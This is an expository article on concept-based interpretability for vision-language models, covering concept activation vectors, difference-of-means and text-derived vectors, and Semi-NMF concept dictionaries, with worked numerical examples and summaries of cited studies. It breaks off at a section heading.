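# Concept-based explanations of vision-language models: concept vectors, concept scores and their limits

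## How vision-language models work and what a concept explanation adds

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Some of these models match pictures with descriptions, and others write captions or answer questions about a picture. A concept-based explanation describes what such a network computes in terms people recognise, like "stripes" or "grass", although the network contains only long lists of numbers. Suppose a captioning model correctly describes a photograph as "a zebra on the savannah". The caption does not show whether the model wrote "zebra" because of the stripes or the grassland. The two appear together in so many photographs that a model could often be right by relying on the grassland alone.

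Models do rely on surroundings in this way. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.2, a model from Meta, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. The model also wrongly reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. In the SpurLens procedure, a language model lists things that often accompany an object, and a detector ranks photographs by how clearly each of these things appears. The model under test then answers yes-or-no questions about the object for photographs from both ends of the ranking. This works for roads and grass but can't work for a zebra's stripes, because the procedure discards any cue that is part of the object itself, such as a laptop's screen, and nobody has a large set of photographs of zebras without stripes.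 Testing whether a model relies on stripes therefore requires looking at the numbers inside it, which SpurLens doesn't use.

### Models that match and models that write

A dual encoder consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs into a shared vector space. The vector for an input is its embedding. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP compares an image embedding $u$ with a text embedding $v$ by their cosine similarity:

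$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so the ratio depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A training batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ possible combinations of image and text. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. To classify a photograph afterwards, one embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the name with the highest similarity to the photograph. A dual encoder therefore only scores the names it is given, for example "zebra" higher than "horse", and does not generate text.

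A multimodal model, which can write text, joins a vision encoder to a language model through a connector. A typical vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which the encoder's layers then adjust using information from the other patches (Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. The connector converts the patch vectors into a form the language model can use like tokens. For LLaVA, an influential open model, Liu, Li and colleagues used a single matrix as the connector (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Multiplying a patch vector by this matrix produces a visual token of the same length as a word's vector. In the first stage of training, they trained only this matrix and froze the rest of the model.

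LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, but it takes a grid of patch vectors from that encoder, whereas CLIP compares a single embedding of the whole image with the text. A high CLIP similarity between a photograph and the word "stripes" therefore does not directly measure what LLaVA's language model receives.

Some newer models drop the vision encoder and feed image patches to the language model after a simple projection. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, report that most multimodal models still have an encoder, but predict that encoder-free models will catch up in training efficiency at budgets well below those of current flagship models. In an encoder-free model, the early layers of the language model do the visual processing, so researchers would have to look there for a concept such as "stripes".

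### Where the word "zebra" sits

The language model produces its caption one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens and the words so far, and the chosen token joins the input for the next step. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, studied a captioner whose connector compresses each picture into ten visual tokens. If every word of the zebra caption is a single token, the positions in that model line up like this:

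| Position | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | visual tokens | nothing used |
| 11 | start-of-sentence marker | a |
| 12 | a | zebra |
| 13 | zebra | on |
| 14 | on | the |
| 15 | the | savannah |

At every position, each layer of the language model computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all these models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. For position $p$ and layer $l$, Parekh and colleagues write it as

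$$h^{p}_{(l+1)} = h^{p}_{(l)} + a^{p}_{(l)} + m^{p}_{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention, the step that moves information from one token's stream to another's, and $m$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is how anything about the photograph gets from positions 1–10 to position 12.

The activation to study for the word "zebra" is the one at position 12, where the model predicts that word. It is easy to pick position 13 by mistake, where the model takes "zebra" as input and predicts the next word, "on". Parekh and colleagues take the activation at position 12 from a late layer, where it includes what the earlier layers added.

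*Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA-1.5 with 576 visual tokens per image, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation vector, which makes about 75 million numbers for the visual tokens of one photograph. Inspecting the numbers one by one doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Concept methods instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates. A concept vector is a direction that someone takes to stand for a concept.

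### Gradients and directional derivatives

To find out whether a direction matters, we can measure how an output, such as the log-probability of "zebra" at position 12, changes as the activation moves along that direction. The gradient of the output is a list with one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the output would change if that number alone increased slightly. A directional derivative is the rate of change when all the numbers move together along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it is the dot product of the gradient with $v$.

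For example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, the gradient of the log-probability of "zebra" is $(2, -1, 0)$, and the "stripes" direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The directional derivative is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so a step of 0.01 towards "stripes" raises the log-probability by about 0.004. This estimate applies to small steps from this particular activation. A large step, or removing the stripes completely, could have a different effect. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built the first widely used concept scores on this quantity in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with stripes and zebras as their running example.

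### What a saliency map leaves open

Saliency maps, an older and more familiar kind of explanation, also use gradients, but take them with respect to pixels. They colour each pixel by how strongly the output depends on it. For the zebra caption, a map that highlighted the animal but not the grass would be evidence against the model having relied on the grassland. It would be little help in telling whether the stripes mattered, because the stripes and the animal's outline occupy the same pixels.

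Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a bird classifier's attribution map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but could not show whether colour or shape had mattered. Maps for other species also almost always highlighted the head or upper body, so they revealed little about what distinguished one bird from another. Some properties cannot be located on a map at all. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, give the example of an image's overall brightness, which belongs to every pixel equally but which a model that classifies medical photographs might well depend on.

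People can also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture, then tested them on pictures without the word to see whether they had relied on the picture or the word. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the word were to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were highly confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. Saliency maps ought to do well on this task, because the picture and the word were in different places and people had to judge which place mattered. The experiment covered only two kinds of map and small classifiers, and later maps may be easier to read.

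A concept explanation would show how much the output depends on "stripes" and how much on "grass". Janizek and colleagues tested their concept method on artificial images where they knew the right answer. It worked for features such as shape but failed for position (top against bottom, left against right), which a saliency map does show. Several methods now combine concept explanations with saliency maps. Achtibat and colleagues split a heat map into one map per concept, and could report that "fur" contributed more than "eye" to the classification of a dog. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows where each concept appears in the image and how it contributes to the prediction.

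### In the image, encoded, used

Someone who says "the model uses stripes" may be conflating three separate questions. The first is whether the image contains stripes, which a person can usually tell by looking. The second is whether the activation encodes stripes, so that one could recover the concept from the numbers. The third is whether the output depends on that encoding, so that "zebra" would become less likely if that part of the activation were different.

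Evidence that a model encodes a concept is fairly easy to find. Kitano and colleagues applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits data into directions that vary independently, to the visual tokens of 740 photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, they found a direction whose highest-scoring tokens lay on zebras, another for broccoli, and others that responded to black regions or to one corner of the picture. This suggests that the visual tokens encode "zebra", but the analysis doesn't involve captions, so it can't show whether a later layer uses that direction when the model writes one.

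A model can encode visual information that has little effect on its output. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and compared the outputs of six models before and after. Zhang selected 83 picture-question pairs on which the blur barely changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL. On these pairs, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could still tell blurred pictures from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, using only the output of each model's own vision encoder. The model's most likely next token changed in just 2–11% of cases. Qwen3-VL's figure of 2% was close to guaranteed by this selection, so the evidence comes from the other five models, whose figures were 6–11%. Even for those models, an unchanged answer may be correct if enough of the picture remains after the blur.

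*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids that difficulty by editing pictures so that the correct answer changes, for example by adding a third leg to an ostrich. On 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. For most of the edited pictures it gave the familiar number, but in about half of those cases, a probe on at least one intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above one half.

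A probe is itself a trained network, and it may pick up information that the model never uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran the model on the ordinary picture and, at one layer at a time, replaced the activation of the last prompt token with the one from the edited picture. In the middle layers, the swap barely moved the answer towards the edited count. At layer 27, about three quarters of the way through the model, the effect more than tripled. The jump came in the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, so the middle layers may still matter through tokens that the swap did not change. The experiment shows that even when a probe can read the count from an activation, the answer may not depend on the count in that activation.

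The questions can also have different answers when the model reports a concept that is absent from the image, as it did with "hydrant" in the street scenes without one. It might likewise report "zebra" for a savannah with no zebra, and a method that checked only the output would score the concept as present.

A concept explanation requires three choices: how to obtain the vector, how to score it and how to name it. An analyst can obtain a vector for "stripes" by contrasting photographs with and without stripes, or use an algorithm to break activations into recurring directions without specifying a concept in advance. The score can measure how strongly the direction appears in an activation, which bears on what the model encodes, or how much the output responds to the direction, which bears on what the model uses. If the analyst started with a concept such as stripes, the name is already fixed.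 Otherwise, the analyst chooses a name afterwards, based on the images that activate the direction most or the words it yields when passed through the model's output layer. If the five most activating photographs all show zebras standing in dry grass, "stripes", "zebra" and "grass" fit the direction equally well, so the choice of name would be arbitrary even if the score were correct.

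## Concept vectors built from example images or from text

An analyst who wants to study "stripes" can show the network examples of stripes and look for the direction that sets their activations apart. Kim and colleagues call such a direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. The analyst collects a set $P$ of photographs with stripes and a set $N$ of random photographs, runs both through the network and records each photograph's activation $f(x)$ at one layer. The next step is to train a linear classifier, which computes

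$$y = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

and labels a photograph as striped if $y$ is positive. The activations for which $y = 0$ form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector $w$ is the boundary's normal, meaning that it stands at right angles to the boundary, and it points to the striped side. The CAV is $w$ scaled to length 1. Other linear models can take the classifier's place, and Janizek and colleagues, for example, use regression.

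The network needs no retraining, and its training data need no labels for stripes. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 images per concept, which they found with a search engine.

With so few images, the analyst has to test the linear classifier on photographs left out of its training. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) studied layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, whose activations have about 341,000 numbers on average. With far more numbers than photographs, a linear classifier can almost always separate the photographs it was trained on, even if the two sets don't differ in any meaningful way. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images also produces a CAV. Because of this, and because the vector varies from run to run, they retrain each CAV many times against new random photographs and keep a concept only if its scores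 are consistent.

High accuracy on new photographs shows that some feature separates the two sets, but that feature may not be the intended concept. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties in photographs. Similarly, if the striped photographs are close-ups of fabric and the random ones show whole scenes, the vector for "stripes" could partly represent "close-up".

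A relative CAV reduces this problem by replacing the random photographs with examples of related concepts. For stripes, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on $P_{\text{stripes}}$ against $P_{\text{dots}} \cup P_{\text{mesh}}$. Anything that all three textures share, such as being a close-up, no longer helps the classifier. The resulting vector has the narrower meaning of stripes as opposed to dots or mesh.

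### The difference of means

A simpler way to get a vector is to skip the classifier and subtract the average activation of the random photographs from that of the striped ones:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \mu_P - \mu_N$$

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call this a pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV. They derive it by predicting each number in the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. The slopes of these predictions together form a vector parallel to $\mu_P - \mu_N$.

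FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the photographs, striped and random together:

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \mu_P - \mu_{P \cup N} = \frac{|N|}{|P| + |N|}\,(\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

The second step holds because $\mu_{P \cup N}$ is the weighted average of $\mu_P$ and $\mu_N$. On the same photographs, PatternCAV and FastCAV produce vectors that differ only in length, so they are identical once scaled to length 1. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate methods.

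Averages are quick to compute. In the tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than training a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for CAVs. For a large CLIP-based vision transformer, it took 1.9 seconds per vector instead of 69 and separated concept images from random ones about equally well (87% against 86%). On this model, the two methods' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, or an angle of about 31 degrees, so their directions differ but are very close for vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries.

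The reason for the gap is easiest to see in Fisher's discriminant, an older linear classifier closely related to the SVM. Its direction is

$$v_{\text{Fisher}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in an activation vary together within each set. If the activations scatter equally in all directions around their means, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the result is the difference of means. Otherwise, $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

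### When the two directions disagree

Suppose an activation has only two numbers:

$$a_1 = c + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the photograph has stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and $n$ is noise that affects both numbers equally, such as the brightness of the photograph. The noise varies widely but averages zero in both sets.

The average activation is $(1, 0)$ with stripes and $(0, 0)$ without, so the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A classifier with this direction would use only $a_1$ and make many mistakes, because either stripes or a bright photograph can make $a_1$ large. A good classifier uses $(1, -1)$, since $a_1 - a_2 = c$ recovers the concept exactly. Although $a_2$ is uninformative about stripes on its own, it gets a large weight because it cancels the noise in $a_1$.

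A photograph without stripes and with $n = 2$ has activation $(2, 2)$. Adding stripes moves the activation by $(1, 0)$, to $(3, 2)$. Moving it by $(1, -1)$ instead would give $(3, 1)$, the activation of a darker picture with twice the normal amount of stripes.

This matters when we use the vector to measure influence. If the model's output is $a_2$, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ and stripes have no effect on it. The directional derivative along the difference of means, $(1, 0)$, is correctly 0, but along the classifier direction, $(1, -1)$, it is negative, as if stripes lowered the output. If the output is $a_1 + a_2$, stripes raise it, but the derivative along the classifier direction is 0. So the classifier direction is the right choice for deciding whether a photograph has stripes, but the effect of adding stripes should be measured with the difference of means.

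Pahde and colleagues tested this on real networks by creating image pairs that differed only in the concept, for example a skin photograph with and without a printed timestamp. Subtracting one activation from the other gives the true direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector, but the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

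They also used the vectors to retrain classifiers that had learned to rely on the timestamp, penalising sensitivity along the concept direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the pixel attributions fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 55% with the SVM's vector. The choice of vector made little difference in two other networks. In ResNet-18, the share fell from 30% to 28% with the difference of means and to 29% with the classifier-based vector. In EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 55% to 52% with the difference of means and stayed at 55% with the classifier-based vector.

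The difference of means works only if the noise averages out. If the striped photographs in the example are also brighter, with an average $n$ of 1 instead of 0, the difference of means becomes $(2, 1)$ and mixes stripes with brightness. The classifier direction would still be $(1, -1)$. Image pairs avoid this problem, but photographs of zebras collected as examples of "stripes" will often also show grass, and the difference of means would then mix stripes with grass.

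### Concepts that no single direction separates

All these methods assume that one direction is enough to represent a concept. Suppose the striped photographs have activations near $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, perhaps because the network represents zebras and striped shirts differently. Suppose also that the other photographs have activations near $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Then no straight line separates the two sets, and the difference between their means is $(0, 0)$.

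*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represents a concept by a region of activation space that can include several clusters of examples. A support vector classifier can learn the region's curved boundary by using a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. The regions described the scatter of concept examples more accurately than single vectors did, and the resulting explanations were closer to human annotations. However, a region has no single direction to add to an activation or remove from it, so it is less convenient for experiments on the model.

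### Concept vectors from text

Collecting example images for thousands of concepts takes a lot of work, especially in medicine, where experts have to label them. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so a concept vector can be built from text instead. To get a vector for "stripes", one can embed several captions, such as "a photo of stripes", and average the results. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate parts of the space, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) also centres both kinds of embedding by subtracting their means.

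This works directly only for CLIP. Any other network has its own activation space, usually with a different number of dimensions, so CLIP's vector for "stripes" doesn't represent stripes there. Three methods address this problem, all built for image classifiers and other vision models that generate no text.

Text2Concept translates the activations of the model under study, the target model, into CLIP's space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran the photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through both models. They then fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that predict CLIP's image embedding $u(x)$ from the target model's activation $f(x)$:

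$$\min_{W,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \| W f(x) + b - u(x) \|^2$$

They can then compare $W f(x) + b$ with the embedding of any text by cosine similarity, without further training. A linear map works surprisingly well. With one, vision transformers trained without labels could sort photographs into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most models did little better than chance at recognising digits, which CLIP also struggled with. The 2025 paper *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses the same map to choose among candidate descriptions of what a classifier responded to.

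Text2Concept leaves the concept vector in CLIP's space. To compute a directional derivative in the target model, it is more convenient to have a vector in the target model's own space. TextCAVs, by Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, therefore use a linear map $h$ from CLIP to the target model, so that the concept vector is

$$v_c = h(t_c)$$

where $t_c$ is CLIP's embedding of the concept's name or description. Moayeri and colleagues had found that mapping in this direction worked less well, possibly because CLIP's embeddings have fewer dimensions than most of the target models' activations. Nicolson and colleagues train a second map $g$ in the opposite direction, and require that a text embedding survive the round trip, so that $g(h(t))$ is close to $t$. They need this extra condition because the target model can't process text, which means that there is no correct activation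 for a sentence that $h$ could learn to predict.

Nicolson and colleagues tested TextCAVs on a chest X-ray classifier in which they had planted a bias. They removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, from the training data, so that a device became a reliable sign of the disease. They then turned 5,000 sentences from radiology reports into vectors and ranked them by how strongly the prediction of atelectasis responded to each. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The method clearly detected the planted bias, but the 13 sentences are harder to interpret. The ordinary classifier may also rely on devices to some extent, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. The researchers raised all three possibilities but could not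 tell which was responsible.

LG-CAV does without a map between the two spaces. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, compute CLIP's similarity between the concept's description and each of about 1,000 images. They then train a vector $v_c$ in the target model's space to reproduce these scores:

$$\min_{v_c} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big( \cos(v_c, f(x)) - s(x) \big)^2$$

Here $s(x)$ is CLIP's score, corrected because cosine similarities in CLIP and in the target model have different typical values. Huang and colleagues shift and scale CLIP's scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of similarities in the target model. On ResNet-18, vectors trained on uncorrected scores recognised concepts with 67% accuracy, compared with 69% for ordinary CAVs. The correction raised the accuracy of the new vectors to 75%, and further refinements raised it to 77%.

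These figures don't show what LG-CAV can do from text alone, because the vectors in this test were also trained on ten labelled images with the concept and ten without. Huang and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the gradient of a related class, which rose from 0.06 to 0.25 on ResNet-18. But they chose the related pairs by using a language model to measure how similar the concept's name was to the class's name. A vector that scores well therefore agrees with what people would expect the classifier to use, which may differ from what it does use.

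All three methods inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Moayeri and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder often fails to capture negation, so a vector for "a street without cars" may be close to one for "a street with cars". For ResNet-18, the accuracy of LG-CAV ranged from 76% to 80% depending on which version or successor of CLIP supplied the scores. When a vector is built from example images, a classifier that fails on new photographs is a sign that the layer may not encode the concept. A map from CLIP provides no such sign, because it returns a vector for any sentence, including one about something the target model has never learned to represent. The analyst therefore still has to check the vector against images.

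### Where to read the vector in a multimodal model

An image classifier has one activation per layer for each picture, but a multimodal model has one for every token at every layer, so an analyst must choose which tokens to use as well as which layer.

The analyst can take a concept vector from a layer of the vision encoder, where it describes what the encoder extracts from the image before the connector and the language model process it. The analyst can also use the visual tokens inside the language model, which hold the information available to that model. There are hundreds of these tokens, and a concept such as stripes may cover only a few, so the analyst has to select or average them.

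A third option is to use the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. This gives one activation for each combination of picture and question. The activation is closer to the output, but it also depends on the wording of the question and may not represent concepts that the question doesn't call for. A vector built at one of these places generally can't be reused at another, because the same direction can represent something different there.

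### What the geometry of concept vectors reveals about errors

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) extracts concept vectors from the visual tokens as they enter the language model. It compares a classifier-based method with one based on averages, using concepts such as "red" and "red square" in three open models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B).

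Their classifier is an attention probe, which learns a direction $u$ and uses it twice. It gives each token $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ that grows with $h_t \cdot u$, and then predicts whether the concept is present from the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot u}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot u}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(k \sum_t \alpha_t \, (h_t \cdot u) + b\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and $k$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The probe can thus find a small red square without being given its location. The alternative is a centroid vector, which is the average of the relevant tokens from images with the concept minus the average of all tokens. FastCAV uses the same idea.

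To test the vectors, Savietto and colleagues tried to make the models report a different colour. For every visual token $h$, they removed the part that lay along the vector for the true colour $A$ and put in the same amount of another colour $B$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

They did this 300 times on 60 real photographs, although they had made the vectors from artificial images of coloured shapes. In a harder test on artificial scenes, they tried to turn one object into another, for example a red square into a blue triangle, without affecting a third object. For these combinations they also tried an intermediate method, which started with the probe vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes and kept only the ten main directions in which they differed. Ten is as many as independent colours and shapes would need. The table shows how often the models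 gave the answer that the intervention was meant to produce.

| Vectors | Colour: Qwen | Colour: InternVL | Colour: Gemma | Object: Qwen | Object: InternVL | Object: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe, main directions only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The failure of the plain probes fits the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, in which a direction that is good for recognising a concept is poor for adding it. But some of the difference between the probes and the centroids on the colour test may come from the images, because the probes learned from scenes with several objects and the centroids from images with a single object. InternVL is an exception, since its reduced probe vectors did better than the centroids on both tests.

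Savietto and colleagues then looked at the angles between centroid vectors. Two objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than two that shared neither. Vectors for 100 hues around the colour wheel formed an uneven closed loop, with the hues that people call "green" bunched together.

These similarities were related to the models' mistakes in a search task, where a model had to say whether a picture with 2 to 40 shapes contained, for example, a purple heart. The models made more errors when the vector of the most confusable other shape was more similar to that of the purple heart. They missed purple hearts, and they also reported purple hearts in pictures that contained only, say, a purple star and a blue heart. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. These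 correlations were computed on averages over groups of trials, so similarity would predict the result for a single picture much less well.

It is also unclear whether the overlap between vectors causes the errors. A purple star and a purple heart have similar vectors, but they also look alike, and any system might confuse them for that reason. A second task, in which the models had to pick the colour closest to a given one, helps to separate these explanations. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence as the score of the chosen answer minus the average score of the others. Confidence correlated with similarity between concept vectors at 0.78 to 0.84, and with distance on the colour wheel at 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which colour the model would choose about equally well, with 67–75% accuracy. The vectors therefore contain information about the models' uncertainty that the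 hues alone do not, although distance on the colour wheel is only a rough measure of how similar two colours look.

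## Concepts found by decomposing a captioning model's activations

A concept vector built from example photographs or text can represent only a concept that someone has already thought of. An analyst who doesn't suspect that a captioner represents hot dogs separately from dogs won't collect photographs of hot dogs. A concept dictionary is a small set of vectors whose weighted sums reconstruct the activations. An algorithm finds these vectors, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the concepts in advance. Researchers first used dictionaries to study image classifiers. Parekh and colleagues applied them to captioning models in a method called CoX-LMM, which builds a separate dictionary for each word under study.

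### From captions to a matrix

For the word "dog", Parekh and colleagues search COCO, a collection of about 120,000 training photographs with five human captions each. They keep a photograph if "dog" appears in both the model's caption and the human captions. They then take the residual-stream activation at the position where the model first predicts "dog", which corresponds to position 12 in the zebra caption. This gives 3,693 activations of 4,096 numbers each, which form the columns of a matrix $Z$.

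This selection limits what the dictionary can contain. Photographs in which the model wrongly reports a dog never enter the matrix, so the dictionary can't help explain errors like the imaginary fire hydrants. The matrix also leaves out photographs that the model captioned without using the word being explained. In a dictionary for "zebra", a herd or a fence could get its own vector, because only some zebra photographs show one. Stripes probably wouldn't, since nearly every photograph in the matrix has them. The dictionary therefore mainly describes how the model's representations of zebras differ from each other, rather than what makes it write "zebra".

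### Factoring the matrix

The next step is to approximate $Z$ by a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$Z \approx UV$$

Parekh and colleagues use 20 concepts per word, so $U$ has 20 columns, each a concept vector. Each column of $V$ holds one photograph's 20 presence scores. Multiplying each concept vector by its score and adding the results rebuilds that photograph's activation.

Many pairs of matrices give equally good approximations, so the analyst has to add constraints, and different constraints produce different concepts.

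| Method | Constraint | A photograph's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles | Any numbers, positive or negative |
| K-means | One score is 1 and the rest are 0 | A single concept |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in $U$ or $V$ | Several concepts, none negative |
| Semi-NMF | No negative numbers in $V$ | Several concepts, none negative |

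Negative scores make PCA hard to interpret. If photographs of black dogs have positive scores for a vector and those of brown dogs have negative scores, the vector needs two names, and a score near zero could mean a white dog or a half-black, half-brown one. K-means has no negative scores, but it assigns each photograph to only one cluster and uses the cluster's average activation as the concept vector. A photograph of a small black dog with long hair therefore gets only one concept, although three descriptions fit the dog.

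NMF avoids both problems and has worked well for image classifiers, whose activations often contain no negative numbers. The residual stream does contain them. Sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative, so the closest that NMF could get to the activation $(2, -3)$ is $(2, 0)$. One could transform the activations first to remove the negative numbers, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may distort their structure. Semi-NMF solves the problem by letting the concept vectors contain negative numbers while keeping the scores non-negative. Parekh and colleagues compute it by minimising

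$$\|Z - UV\|_F^2 + \lambda \|V\|_1 \quad \text{with } V \ge 0 \text{ and } \|u_k\| \le 1$$

The first term is the sum of the squared errors over all entries of $Z$. The second term is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of all the scores, so a concept gets a positive score only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This keeps most scores at zero, which makes sense if a photograph shows only a few of the 20 concepts. Without the limit on the length of each $u_k$, the algorithm could make the penalty negligible by making the vectors longer and the scores smaller.

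Semi-NMF has also done well on text-only language models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied it to the small networks inside each layer and compared the results with those of sparse autoencoders, which learn far larger dictionaries. The Semi-NMF directions recognised concepts about as well as the autoencoders' directions and steered the text towards them better. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that there are still few systematic large-scale comparisons.

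Twenty concepts is a small dictionary. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) studies a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents, although these have to cover every word and picture. Parekh and colleagues chose 20 because it was generally the smallest number that at least halved the squared error compared with having no concepts. By this measure, the dictionary can still miss nearly half of what is in the activations, and what it misses may matter to the output.

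### Scoring a new photograph

To score a new photograph, Parekh and colleagues keep the concept vectors fixed and look for the scores that minimise the same objective for its activation $z$:

$$v(z) = \arg\min_{v \ge 0} \; \|z - Uv\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k v_k$$

Suppose the dictionary has only two concept vectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the penalty $\lambda$ is 1 and the activation is $(2, 0.5)$. The quantity to minimise is

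$$(2 - v_1)^2 + v_1 + (0.5 - v_2)^2 + v_2$$

We can choose the two scores separately because no term contains both. The derivative with respect to $v_1$ is $-2(2 - v_1) + 1$, which is zero at $v_1 = 1.5$. The derivative with respect to $v_2$ is $-2(0.5 - v_2) + 1 = 2v_2$, which is positive for any $v_2$ above zero, so the best choice is $v_2 = 0$. In general, when the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, each score is the activation's component along its vector minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative.

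The second concept is present in the activation but missing from the explanation. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores would be 1.9 and 0.4. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the concept was too weak for the chosen penalty.

Semi-NMF doesn't require concept vectors to be at right angles, and when they aren't, their scores also depend on each other. If we replace the second vector with $(0.8, 0.6)$ and keep $\lambda = 1$, the scores become 1.06 and 0.56. The activation and the first concept vector haven't changed, but the first concept's score has dropped by about 30% because a similar vector now accounts for part of the activation. So it makes little sense to compare a concept's score with that of a similar concept from another dictionary.

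### Grounding a concept in images and words

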